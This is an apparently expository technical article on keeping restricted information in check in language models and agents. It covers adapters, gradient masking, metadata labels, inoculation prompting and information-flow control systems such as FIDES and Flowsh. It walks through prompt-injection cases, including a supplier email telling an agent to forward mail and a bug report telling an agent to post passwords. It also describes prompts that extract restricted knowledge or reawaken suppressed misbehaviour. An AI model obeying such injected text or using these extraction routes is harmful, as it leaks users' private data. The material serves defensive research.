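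Jayaraman and colleagues formally define an answer as acceptable if it depends only on weights changed by the reader's own collections and weights that belong to no collection. Their system meets this condition by construction, as long as users can't alter their own credentials. The system also needs a base model that wasn't trained on restricted data. If a leaked secret memo was in the public model's pretraining data, every reader has access to whatever the model learned from it.

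Even with perfect labels, Selective Gradient Masking does not guarantee that biology knowledge stays in the biology weights. Those weights are active while the shared weights learn from unlabelled articles, so what the biology weights have learned can influence the updates to the shared weights. The effect may be tiny, but nobody has proved a limit on it.

The same mixing lets masking work even when some labels are missing. Adapters depend more on complete labels, because a restricted document without a label goes into the shared data. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, adapters scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects, no better than filtering. Adapters therefore suit an organisation with well-marked documents, while masking is more useful to a developer trying to contain hazardous biology scattered across the web.

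How much leakage is acceptable also depends on the type of harm. A model that is much worse at virology is less useful to an attacker, even if it remembers a little. With state secrets, revealing a single name may cause all the harm. In the Spanish test, the leak was equivalent to 965,000 tokens, or very roughly 1,900 pages at 500 tokens a page. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, but officials would not accept the release of 1,900 secret pages even if the rest stayed protected.

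### The classification of a model trained on secrets

Under Denning's rule, a model trained on documents from several compartments takes the join of all their labels. Adapters partly allow separate parts of the weights to carry their own labels, as portion marks do for parts of a document. The public base model stays unclassified, and an adapter trained on SECRET documents in compartment A is a SECRET file in compartment A. When software loads the adapters for A and B together, the model's output takes the join of both adapters' labels and the labels of any documents in its context.

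Separate adapters partly solve the problem of the analyst's agent that needed to write to a colleague with access only to A. Software can start a new session with an empty context, load only the adapter for A, and supply only documents the colleague may read. The resulting note needs no mark for B. Clearing the context alone wouldn't be enough if the same weights had been trained on both compartments.

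Adapters also make mistakes easier to repair. If someone accidentally puts a TOP SECRET memo in the SECRET collection, the agency can discard one adapter and retrain it without the memo. If it had a separate adapter for every combination of ten compartments, it would have to retrain the 512 that were trained on the memo.

Deleting the reserved weights from a masked model is like redacting a document, and an official would have to decide whether the rest is safe to release. The evidence so far comes from small models and from tests of how well they predict text, which is a weak basis for declassifying anything. Until someone can prove a limit on how much information leaks into the remaining weights, those weights should keep the label of everything they were trained on.

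In 2026 the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes commercial models already running on classified systems, but doesn't report that any such training has begun. Labelling is much simpler when a model is only run on classified documents than when it is trained on them. The documents enter the model's context, but its weights don't change, and nothing classified remains once the software deletes the session and its records. Training changes the weights, so the company can no longer take them back to its own unclassified computers.

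An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so an agency that changes suppliers has to train its adapters again. It therefore needs to keep the original documents, with their labels, for as long as it wants to use what a model learned from them. The Pentagon is one agency that has changed suppliers. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies.

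## Training a model with the label in view

A developer can put a label in front of the text it describes and train the model on both together, a method researchers call metadata conditioning. The model then processes the label itself. By contrast, ordinary software reads the label when filters drop labelled text or when separate modules confine most of what the model learns from it to particular weights. Metadata conditioning adds almost no computation and keeps text that a filter would remove, but any control depends on what the model learns to do with the label.

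### Why the model still learns the text

With metadata conditioning, the label *m* comes before the document's own tokens, and training minimises this loss:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *m*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *θ* denotes the model's weights and *x*ₜ the document's *t*-th token. The sum is the negative log-probability of the whole text given its label. Developers usually leave the label's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it. The sum still includes every token of the text, whereas Rathi and Radford's loss masking leaves some of them out.

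A label such as "do not learn this" doesn't stop training from updating the model on the labelled text. A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct token probability *p*, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a secret memo names a meeting place to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, so 1 − *p* is 0.999. Writing SECRET in front may help the model predict the memo's layout and tone, but it doesn't help the model predict the place, so 1 − *p* is still about 0.999. A label reduces what the model learns from a token only if it makes the token easier to predict. It therefore helps least with unpredictable facts like the meeting place, which are the ones officials most want to protect.

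The label may affect how the model stores the fact. The model could learn where the meeting is, or only that memos headed SECRET give that location, but the weights contain the location either way.

### What the model predicts when the label is missing

People who use the finished model often supply no label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe a simplified case in which the prediction is then an average over the possible labels, weighted by how likely each is given the prompt *c*:

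*p*(*x* | *c*) = Σₘ *p*(*x* | *c*, *m*) *p*(*m* | *c*)

In their example, a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can shift a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit towards writing like Reddit. The same arithmetic applies to restricted text. Suppose 2% of the training documents are labelled "restricted" and the rest "public". A user asks for a fact that appears almost only in restricted documents. The model answers correctly with probability 60% under the restricted label and 0.1% under the public one. The user can also add phrases that occur independently of each other and are each 21 times as common in restricted documents as in public ones.

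| Prompt | Weight on "restricted" | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the label "public" | 0% | 0.1% |
| Question alone | 2% | 1.3% |
| Question with one such phrase | 30% | 18% |
| Question with two such phrases | 90% | 54% |
| Question with the label "restricted" | 100% | 60% |

In the second row, for example, 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.1% is about 1.3%. As Castillo and colleagues point out, whoever writes the context controls the weights in this average. Two phrases of jargon recover most of what the restricted label would give, without triggering a check for forbidden labels.

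A trained model only approximates this average, and may do it badly if it has rarely had to manage without labels.

### Labels that make training more efficient

Most research on labels in pretraining aims to help a model learn faster by labeling each text with its source, not to protect secrets. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, which puts the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data.

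The final stretch of plain text is essential. A model that had website names throughout training scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each website's name with a random string, and the score stayed at 56.7. The model evidently benefits from labels that show which documents belong together, even when the labels are meaningless. A usage restriction in training text, such as "research only", could work in the same way, identifying a group of documents without teaching the model anything about permission.

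Later work has made the size of the benefit less certain. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label on a model of similar size. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models' averages differed by 0.2 points. Quality scores and topic labels didn't speed up training. Neither did MeCo, which scored the same as ordinary training in the test with examples. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that different data, models or testing software may explain this. Gao and colleagues had also run each of their experiments only once, because of the cost.

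Half a year later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, revised the finding about quality and topic. The earlier labels had been too coarse. These are average scores on nine tests, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Label in front of each text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, at least ten times finer | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 types | 46.7 |
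| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Web address | 47.7 |
| Five new tokens with no set meaning | 47.1 |

The gains are small, and the last row suggests that part of them doesn't come from information in the label. In that row, the same five tokens preceded every text, so they carried no information about any particular document. Combining a web address with a fine-grained quality score worked no better in the end than using either alone.

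Like the coarse labels in this table, a sensitivity level has only a few possible values, so it probably wouldn't speed up training. A developer would have to justify including it by the control it gives. A detailed provenance tag might speed up training enough to be worth including for that reason alone.

At least one large model has used such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens and released in February 2026. StepFun put a readable line before each training example giving its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict this line as well as the text. After that, the line stayed in view but no longer counted towards the loss. StepFun reasons that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so all further training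 could go towards the text. StepFun's account of the labels includes no comparison with an unlabelled model, so their contribution is unknown. None of the fields it lists records sensitivity or permitted use.

### Labels that change what the model writes

Using labels to steer a model's output is an older practice. CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on text with "control codes" such as the source domain, and users chose a code to get that kind of text. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues marked passages of pretraining text as good or bad according to a score for human preferences, then prompted the finished model for "good" text. The bad passages stayed in the training data, so the model could learn language and facts from them without imitating them by default. In models of around 100 million parameters, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did.

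Website names in the prompt can steer MeCo models too, even after their final training on plain text. Gao and colleagues gave one model the same common-sense questions with different website names in front. It scored 60.9 with the name of a trivia site, 54.7 with no name and 53.6 with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The weights were identical each time, so the label changed only how much of the model's knowledge reached its answers.

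Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that topic and format labels steer a model well even though they don't speed up its training. They also made the effect stronger by adjusting the model's scores for the next token:

*s* = *s*₀ + *γ*(*s*ₘ − *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is a token's score without the label and *s*ₘ is its score with the label. Setting *γ* to 0 ignores the label, and setting it to 1 gives the label's ordinary effect. The experiments mostly used 1.5, which exaggerates that effect.

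In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and inserted a special tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", into the unsafe passages. Safe text never contained the tag. They placed the tags at random positions and added enough to equal 5% of the passage's length, which worked better in tests than 3% or 10%.

Their headline result is a fall in attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is the combined effect of several measures. Maini and colleagues had language models rewrite unsafe text with explanations of its dangers, and turn the worst of it into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and into moral lessons. They then measured attack success after fine-tuning each model on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training:

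| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added as well | 8.4% |

The tags were added last and account for 11.6 percentage points of the 30.4-point fall, or about 38%. That is their effect on a model that already has the other measures, and tags on raw web text might have a larger or smaller effect.

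Some of the 11.6 points may also come from a second use of the tag, during text generation. In a procedure called Safe Beam Search, software keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest. The software is therefore an enforcement point that uses the model as its classifier. Anyone with the weights can skip the procedure, or reverse it to keep the candidates most likely to lead to the tag.

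Maini and colleagues argue that tags must be present from the start, because attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against a model that was first given tags in fine-tuning. But they describe that model's pretraining as standard, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the timing of the tags. If anything, the 30% roughly indicates how well tags work with few other safety measures.

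### When a label affects learning

A label can sometimes influence how much a model learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about what invented names referred to. Each statement began with one of two random strings. One string marked statements that agreed with question-and-answer examples in the same training data, and the other marked statements that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the models on new statements that had the same strings but no corresponding examples. The models made more use of the new statements marked with the string that had previously signalled agreement, without being told what either string meant.

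This qualifies the argument about gradients. The text always contributes to the update, but earlier training can make the update's effect depend partly on a label. Labels are still a weak control. The models learned only a difference in degree, from many examples in which the label predicted whether a statement was useful. A permission label doesn't predict usefulness, because a restricted memo is usually as accurate as a public one. A model that has learned to discount a document may also still be able to repeat it.

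The label's position also affects what the model learns. In source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024, an identifier follows each document instead of preceding it. These models process text from left to right, so the identifier can't help them predict the document. Instead, they learn to produce the identifier after the text, which lets them give a source for their output. This makes the provenance tag useful after training, although the model is predicting the source and may give the wrong one.

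Training with labels can also make a model perform worse without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial languages. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each language's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. The label revealed none, one, three or all five choices, and half of the training sentences had no label. The researchers then gave each model the first few tokens of a sentence, without a label, and counted how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

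| Choices revealed by the label in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 10 tokens | Prompt of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed on short prompts and recovered on longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues found that these models were bad at inferring the label from a few tokens, so their estimates of *p*(*m* | *c*) in the mixture were poor. This probably also explains why web addresses helped only when prompts included worked examples.

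Without the label, such a model might not output restricted text if the prompt is very short. But this protection disappears as the prompt grows, and somebody trying to extract restricted text can write as long a prompt as the model accepts.

### Labels meant to confine bad behaviour

Training examples sometimes teach a model both something developers want and something they don't. Code that solves a problem may also be insecure, and fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave outside programming, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds to each such example an instruction requesting the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction acts as a label, and the developer hopes the model will associate the bad behaviour with it.

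The method works best when the instruction already produces the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in one of two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly various instructions drew out the bad behaviour before training and how well each one suppressed it afterwards. The two measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. A plausible explanation is that when the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, 1 − *p* is small, so the gradient is small and the model learns little from that answer. But no instruction can make a model likely to produce a secret it has never encountered. Inoculation therefore suits habits that a model can already produce on request, and is much less useful for new facts.

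The model also needs to know what the label means. In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculating instruction. An invented tag has no such associations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to supply them. They added a new "quarantine" token to a model with 120 billion parameters, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt placing it in quarantine mode.

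Outside quarantine mode, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model trained without the special documents. For other kinds of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German, still spread to ordinary use, so the label confined only some of what the data taught. The developer can also block the special token so that the model can't put itself into quarantine mode by writing it.

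However, when the prompt told the model in ordinary text that it was "in quarantine mode", without the special token, the rates rose to 51% and 37%, about as high as with no protection. The words "simulation" and "sandbox" also raised them. None of these words had any effect before the fine-tuning on harmful advice. The method also didn't work consistently at 30 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well in most comparisons. O'Brien, Young and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on the method as a main safeguard.

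Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in ordinary inoculation prompting. Their models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the prompt "You write secure code" could make a model inoculated against insecure code misbehave again.

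A model can treat a feature of the text as a label even when nobody has attached one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip. Clean results on unlabelled prompts are therefore poor evidence that a label has contained unwanted behaviour.

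A partial remedy is to show the model what the label doesn't cover. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a method that gives the inoculating instruction only to examples with the unwanted trait. The clean examples get other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and direct negations of the instruction. This is meant to narrow the trigger so that a prompt with the opposite meaning no longer sets off the behaviour, but the behaviour remains in the model and the narrower trigger can still set it off.

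### Better control over a label that withholds nothing

The obvious improvement is to stop users from influencing the label at all. Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate channel. During training, the channel marked a selection of features, from a set of 844, as present or absent in each stretch of about 256 tokens. The part of the model that writes text can read the channel, but the text cannot change what the operator puts there. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents so that earlier text would be a poor guide to what came next and the model would have to rely on the labels.

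The model's steering kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on comparable models. This is the best answer so far to the problem in the mixture example, because the operator can set a feature directly instead of leaving it to the prompt. The model predicts any features the operator leaves unset, so those still depend on the text. The protection also assumes that the attacker controls only the prompt, since anyone with the weights can set the channel to any value.

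Labels may even make restricted text easier to extract. In the experiments of Higuchi and colleagues, models trained with labels predicted text no better than ordinary models when the label was missing, but much better when it was present. Anyone who learns the label on secret documents could therefore find them easier to reproduce than if the model had been trained without labels. A random string would be harder to guess than the word SECRET, but a user might not need the exact label. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found, for two behaviours in two sizes of model, that a prompt tends to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording. This is only a correlation, but if it holds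 more widely, blocking prompts worded like the label would miss many others that have the same effect.

A label in the training text thus influences what a model outputs but doesn't remove information from its weights, which still take the join of all the documents' labels. A developer who must keep virology or state secrets from some users has to leave that text out of training or train it into weights that can be detached. Conditioning on labels is better suited to traits such as tone or toxicity, where an occasional lapse does limited harm.

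## Enforcing labels on agents with software outside the model

Labels in a model's training text only influence what it writes, but developers can control an agent's actions more firmly because ordinary software carries out every tool call. That software can check the labels on the data involved and refuse the call, whatever the model has written. This approach, called information-flow control, applies Denning's rule for combining labels to everything in the agent's context.

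### One task, step by step

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of the company's prototypes, divides the method into three steps. Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. The agent's software then labels the model's output with the join of the labels in the model's context. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against a set of rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The policy engine is a conventional program, so the same labels always produce the same decision.

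In the example below, the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is a list of people who may read the item. The join is untrusted if any item is untrusted, and its list of readers includes only the people who are on every item's list.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise two recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Mara. Ben, a colleague, wrote the first email and copied in Mara. Sam, a supplier, sent the second to Ana alone and hid an instruction in it, known as a prompt injection, telling the agent to forward the latest email in her mailbox to an outside address. The software treats the text of every email as untrusted and lists the email's sender and recipients as its readers.

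| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent opens Ben's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Mara |
| The agent opens Sam's email | Untrusted | Ana |
| The agent tries to send Mara the summary | Untrusted, so the call is refused | Ana, so the call is refused |

A typical rule for email lets the agent send a message if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, or if the agent decided to send it while its context was trusted. Once the agent has opened Sam's email, neither condition holds, because Mara isn't allowed to read what Sam wrote to Ana, and Sam's text could have prompted the decision to send. The rule therefore blocks Ana's own request as well as the instruction hidden in Sam's email.

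If the agent had opened only Ben's email, it could have sent the summary to Mara, who already had the text. The exception for trusted contexts lets Ana send her private notes to somebody new, because no outsider's text was present that could have caused the message.

### Hiding text from the planning model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can complete Ana's task. FIDES keeps the emails out of the context of the model that plans the work. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context's, software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. FIDES hides only what it has to, so if an email's date is trusted but its body isn't, the model sees the date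 and a placeholder for the body.

A second, quarantined model reads the hidden text. It has no tools, so an instruction in an email can change what it writes but can't make it send anything. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this idea in 2023.

With FIDES, Ana's task goes like this:

1. The agent fetches both emails, and the software puts their text in variables. The context stays trusted.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model for a summary. This goes into a new variable, labelled untrusted and readable only by Ana.
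3. The agent asks to send that variable to Mara. She isn't on its list of readers, but the agent chose the action and the recipient in a trusted context, so the call goes through.

Sam can still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty, but he can't change where it is sent. A stricter policy could also require the summary's contents to be trusted, but then no summary of these emails would go out.

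Other tasks require the planning model to use information from the hidden text. If Ana asks for a calendar entry whenever somebody requests a meeting, the agent has to check whether anybody has. It can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted, or it can have the quarantined model check while software restricts the answer to yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's format in the label because a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy can then accept a yes or no drawn from untrusted text and still reject a free-form sentence.

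### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that tracking labels in this way can enforce explicit secrecy. This property means that if the same sequence of tool calls is carried out in two situations that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can observe must be the same in both. The property applies where the policy always enforces the list of readers, so the exception for trusted contexts is a deliberate, partial weakening of it.

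It also leaves out implicit flows, in which an agent's choice of calls reveals something about a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because blocking such flows would in effect bar the agent from any publicly visible action once it had used a secret. They also exclude signals such as timing.

The rules also don't ensure good judgement. In one banking test, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This didn't break any rules, because the amount was trusted data and the untrusted description had stayed hidden.

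### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 36 attacks hidden in the data. When Costa and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o without policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either.

That zero is partly a result of how the test data was labelled. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were correct by design. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it is not evidence that a company could assign such labels before an attack.

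Task completion, in per cent and without attacks, was as follows with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Basic agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

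Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES scores only about 6 points below the basic agent when neither runs checks, and 16 points above it when both do. Somebody deciding whether to adopt FIDES should compare the basic agent without checks to FIDES with them, which scores about 23 points lower.

The policy is meant to cause some of this loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy engine can't distinguish from an attack. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent has to look up, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Better models recover some of the remaining loss. On GPT-4o, FIDES with checks averaged only 50.0%. These runs don't test the whole design, because they left out the restricted answer formats and hid text only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret.

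### Other ways to keep the context's label loose

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model writes the plan as a program, and an interpreter enforces the policy as it runs the program. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas an agent in FIDES may open a variable and accept the stricter label. CaMeL would suit Ana's summary, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain, but it suits a request like "do what the file says" much less well, because those steps depend on the file.

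*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) blanks out text instead of putting it in variables. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that matter for the next action. Software takes the join of their labels and removes any text the join doesn't cover. If the next call would still break the policy, the user has to confirm it. The screener can be a second language model or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each passage influences the output. Screening mistakes don't expose the removed text, because the planning model never receives it, but they can cause needless confirmations or remove something the task needs. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack. In Ana's case, both emails matter to the summary, so she would have to confirm the call.

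Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, ask which documents the answer really needed. The model first answers from the full set of documents, *C*. Software then tries a looser label and keeps only the documents that label allows, *C*′. It accepts the smaller set if

*U*(*C*) − *U*(*C*′) ≤ *λ*

where *U* measures how well the model predicts its original answer from a set of documents and *λ* is the loss the developer will tolerate. The model then writes a new answer from *C*′ alone, so the looser label is justified. If Sam's email only repeated Ben's news, this method could drop it, and the summary could go to Mara without anyone's approval.

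In a test on agent conversations, the method gave a looser label than a model's own prediction in more than 85% of cases. Zhong and colleagues object to the number of extra model calls it needs, which they estimate at 16 to 64 for a typical set of four to six levels, compared with one for their screener. Both methods also leave a small implicit flow, because the choice of what to drop depends on all the text, including the dropped part.

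### Counting the approvals

An agent can ask a person about a refused call instead of giving up. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they set protected agents that never asked for help against unprotected ones that, in real use, would need approval for every consequential action. They therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo, assuming that the user grants each request. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

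| Agent | Approvals, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, which is built on FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and rules so that the model can look for a way to do the task without needing approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, meaning to treat it as trusted, instead of approving each call that follows. For an emailed to-do list with ten items, the user would then answer one question instead of ten.

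How much PRUDENTIA helps depends on the model. With o3-mini, it needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES, though it completed more tasks without any approvals. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, nearly half of FIDES's 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The count covers only completed tasks, so an agent can also lower it by failing at tasks that need many approvals.

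On WASP, a set of 84 attacks on web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. This was an easy case because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues tested neither CaMeL nor RTBAS, so their approval counts can't be used to rank all five designs. Siddiqui and colleagues' method only assigns labels and needs a separate policy to decide when to ask for approval.

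### Label creep among several agents

When agents pass work to each other, label creep spreads from one agent's context to the next. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in November 2026 with over 9,000 abstract tasks (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*).

The simulation divided each task's 4 to 20 tool calls among the agents, and some calls depended on the results of others. Some calls also introduced a high-sensitivity label. An agent that received or relayed labelled text kept the label for the rest of the task, and nothing could lower it. Gregory and colleagues measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

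The comparison covered nine networks, including a mesh, where every agent can contact every other, and a star, where all messages pass through a hub. Denser networks, those with a larger share of the possible direct links, lost less utility (the correlation between density and lost utility was −0.96). Sparse networks lost more because their messages pass through intermediaries. Once a star's hub has relayed one sensitive message, everything it relays afterwards carries the high label. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, the star lost about five percentage points more than the best possible network for the task, and a ring lost about three more.

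Dense networks have more links for the security software to watch. A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network in which each possible link has a 30% chance of existing. They expect it to need 70% fewer links than a mesh and to perform nearly as well, but the five-agent network they sampled this way had only 30% fewer.

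Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the loss and is probably the easiest of these measures to apply. For example, a company could have one agent handle all its banking.

The simulation ran without a language model and did not test whether real agents would split up work this way. It also counted a call as lost even if the policy would have allowed it, and the correlation rests on only nine networks. Still, even the best possible network lost some calls, so a system designed well from the start will sometimes need a way to lower labels.

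### Who may lower a label

In government, only certain officials may declassify a document. An agent's designer similarly has to decide who may declassify data, and also who may mark untrusted data as trusted. Letting the planning model do either would make the labels ineffective, because an attacker who fooled the model could then remove them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, treats the model as untrusted and describes authorising such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge.

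The user is the obvious candidate, but people approve things carelessly. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests might help, although endorsement makes each one matter more. A user who endorses a ten-item to-do list after reading three items has also endorsed anything an attacker put in the other seven. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse data, but have them approve each disclosure individually instead of declassifying data in bulk, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

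A policy can also authorise releases in advance, as the exception for trusted contexts does. This exception prevents a prompt injection from triggering a release, but it doesn't stop the model from attaching the wrong file. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator could remove the exception to catch such mistakes, which would require more approvals.

Restricted answer formats are another form of declassification. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but fourteen can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, enough to identify any four-digit PIN. In FIDES, the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't get stricter as answers accumulate, and a policy that accepts such answers would also need to count them.

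Costa and colleagues also mention having software mark a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. The agent would be only as safe as the detector, and an attacker could keep rewording an injection until it got through. A digital signature is harder to defeat but proves only who wrote the document. The position paper suggests that signed documentation might justify a looser label, as long as a policy authorises it and the software keeps checking what the agent does.

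### Microsoft's Agent Framework and Flowsh

Microsoft has built FIDES into Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who make agents. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental and available only in Python. The example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An attacker adds a paragraph to a public report telling the agent to open a file of passwords and post them as a comment. The agent may well open the file, but the software then marks the agent's context as private. Because the tool for posting comments accepts only public material, the software refuses the call or asks a person whether to allow it.

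GitHub's command-line agent uses similar labels in an experimental mode. GitHub's server marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The rule is simple enough to apply everywhere, but a private repository can easily include text copied from an outsider.

Agents that write software need a shell, a program that runs typed commands, but a command's effects are hard to predict from its text. Flowsh, a research prototype by Kim and colleagues, therefore records the files a command opens and the servers it contacts as it runs, and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows or asks the user if it doesn't. It can't undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

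Flowsh also stores labels with files. If a command saves text from an untrusted website, the saved file is still untrusted when a different session opens it a week later. The tracking is coarse, because opening a file counts as reading all of it and a whole site such as GitHub has a single label.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The loose sandbox in the first row permits every operation but requests approval for any call it can't guarantee to be safe:

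| | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh, no approvals available | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

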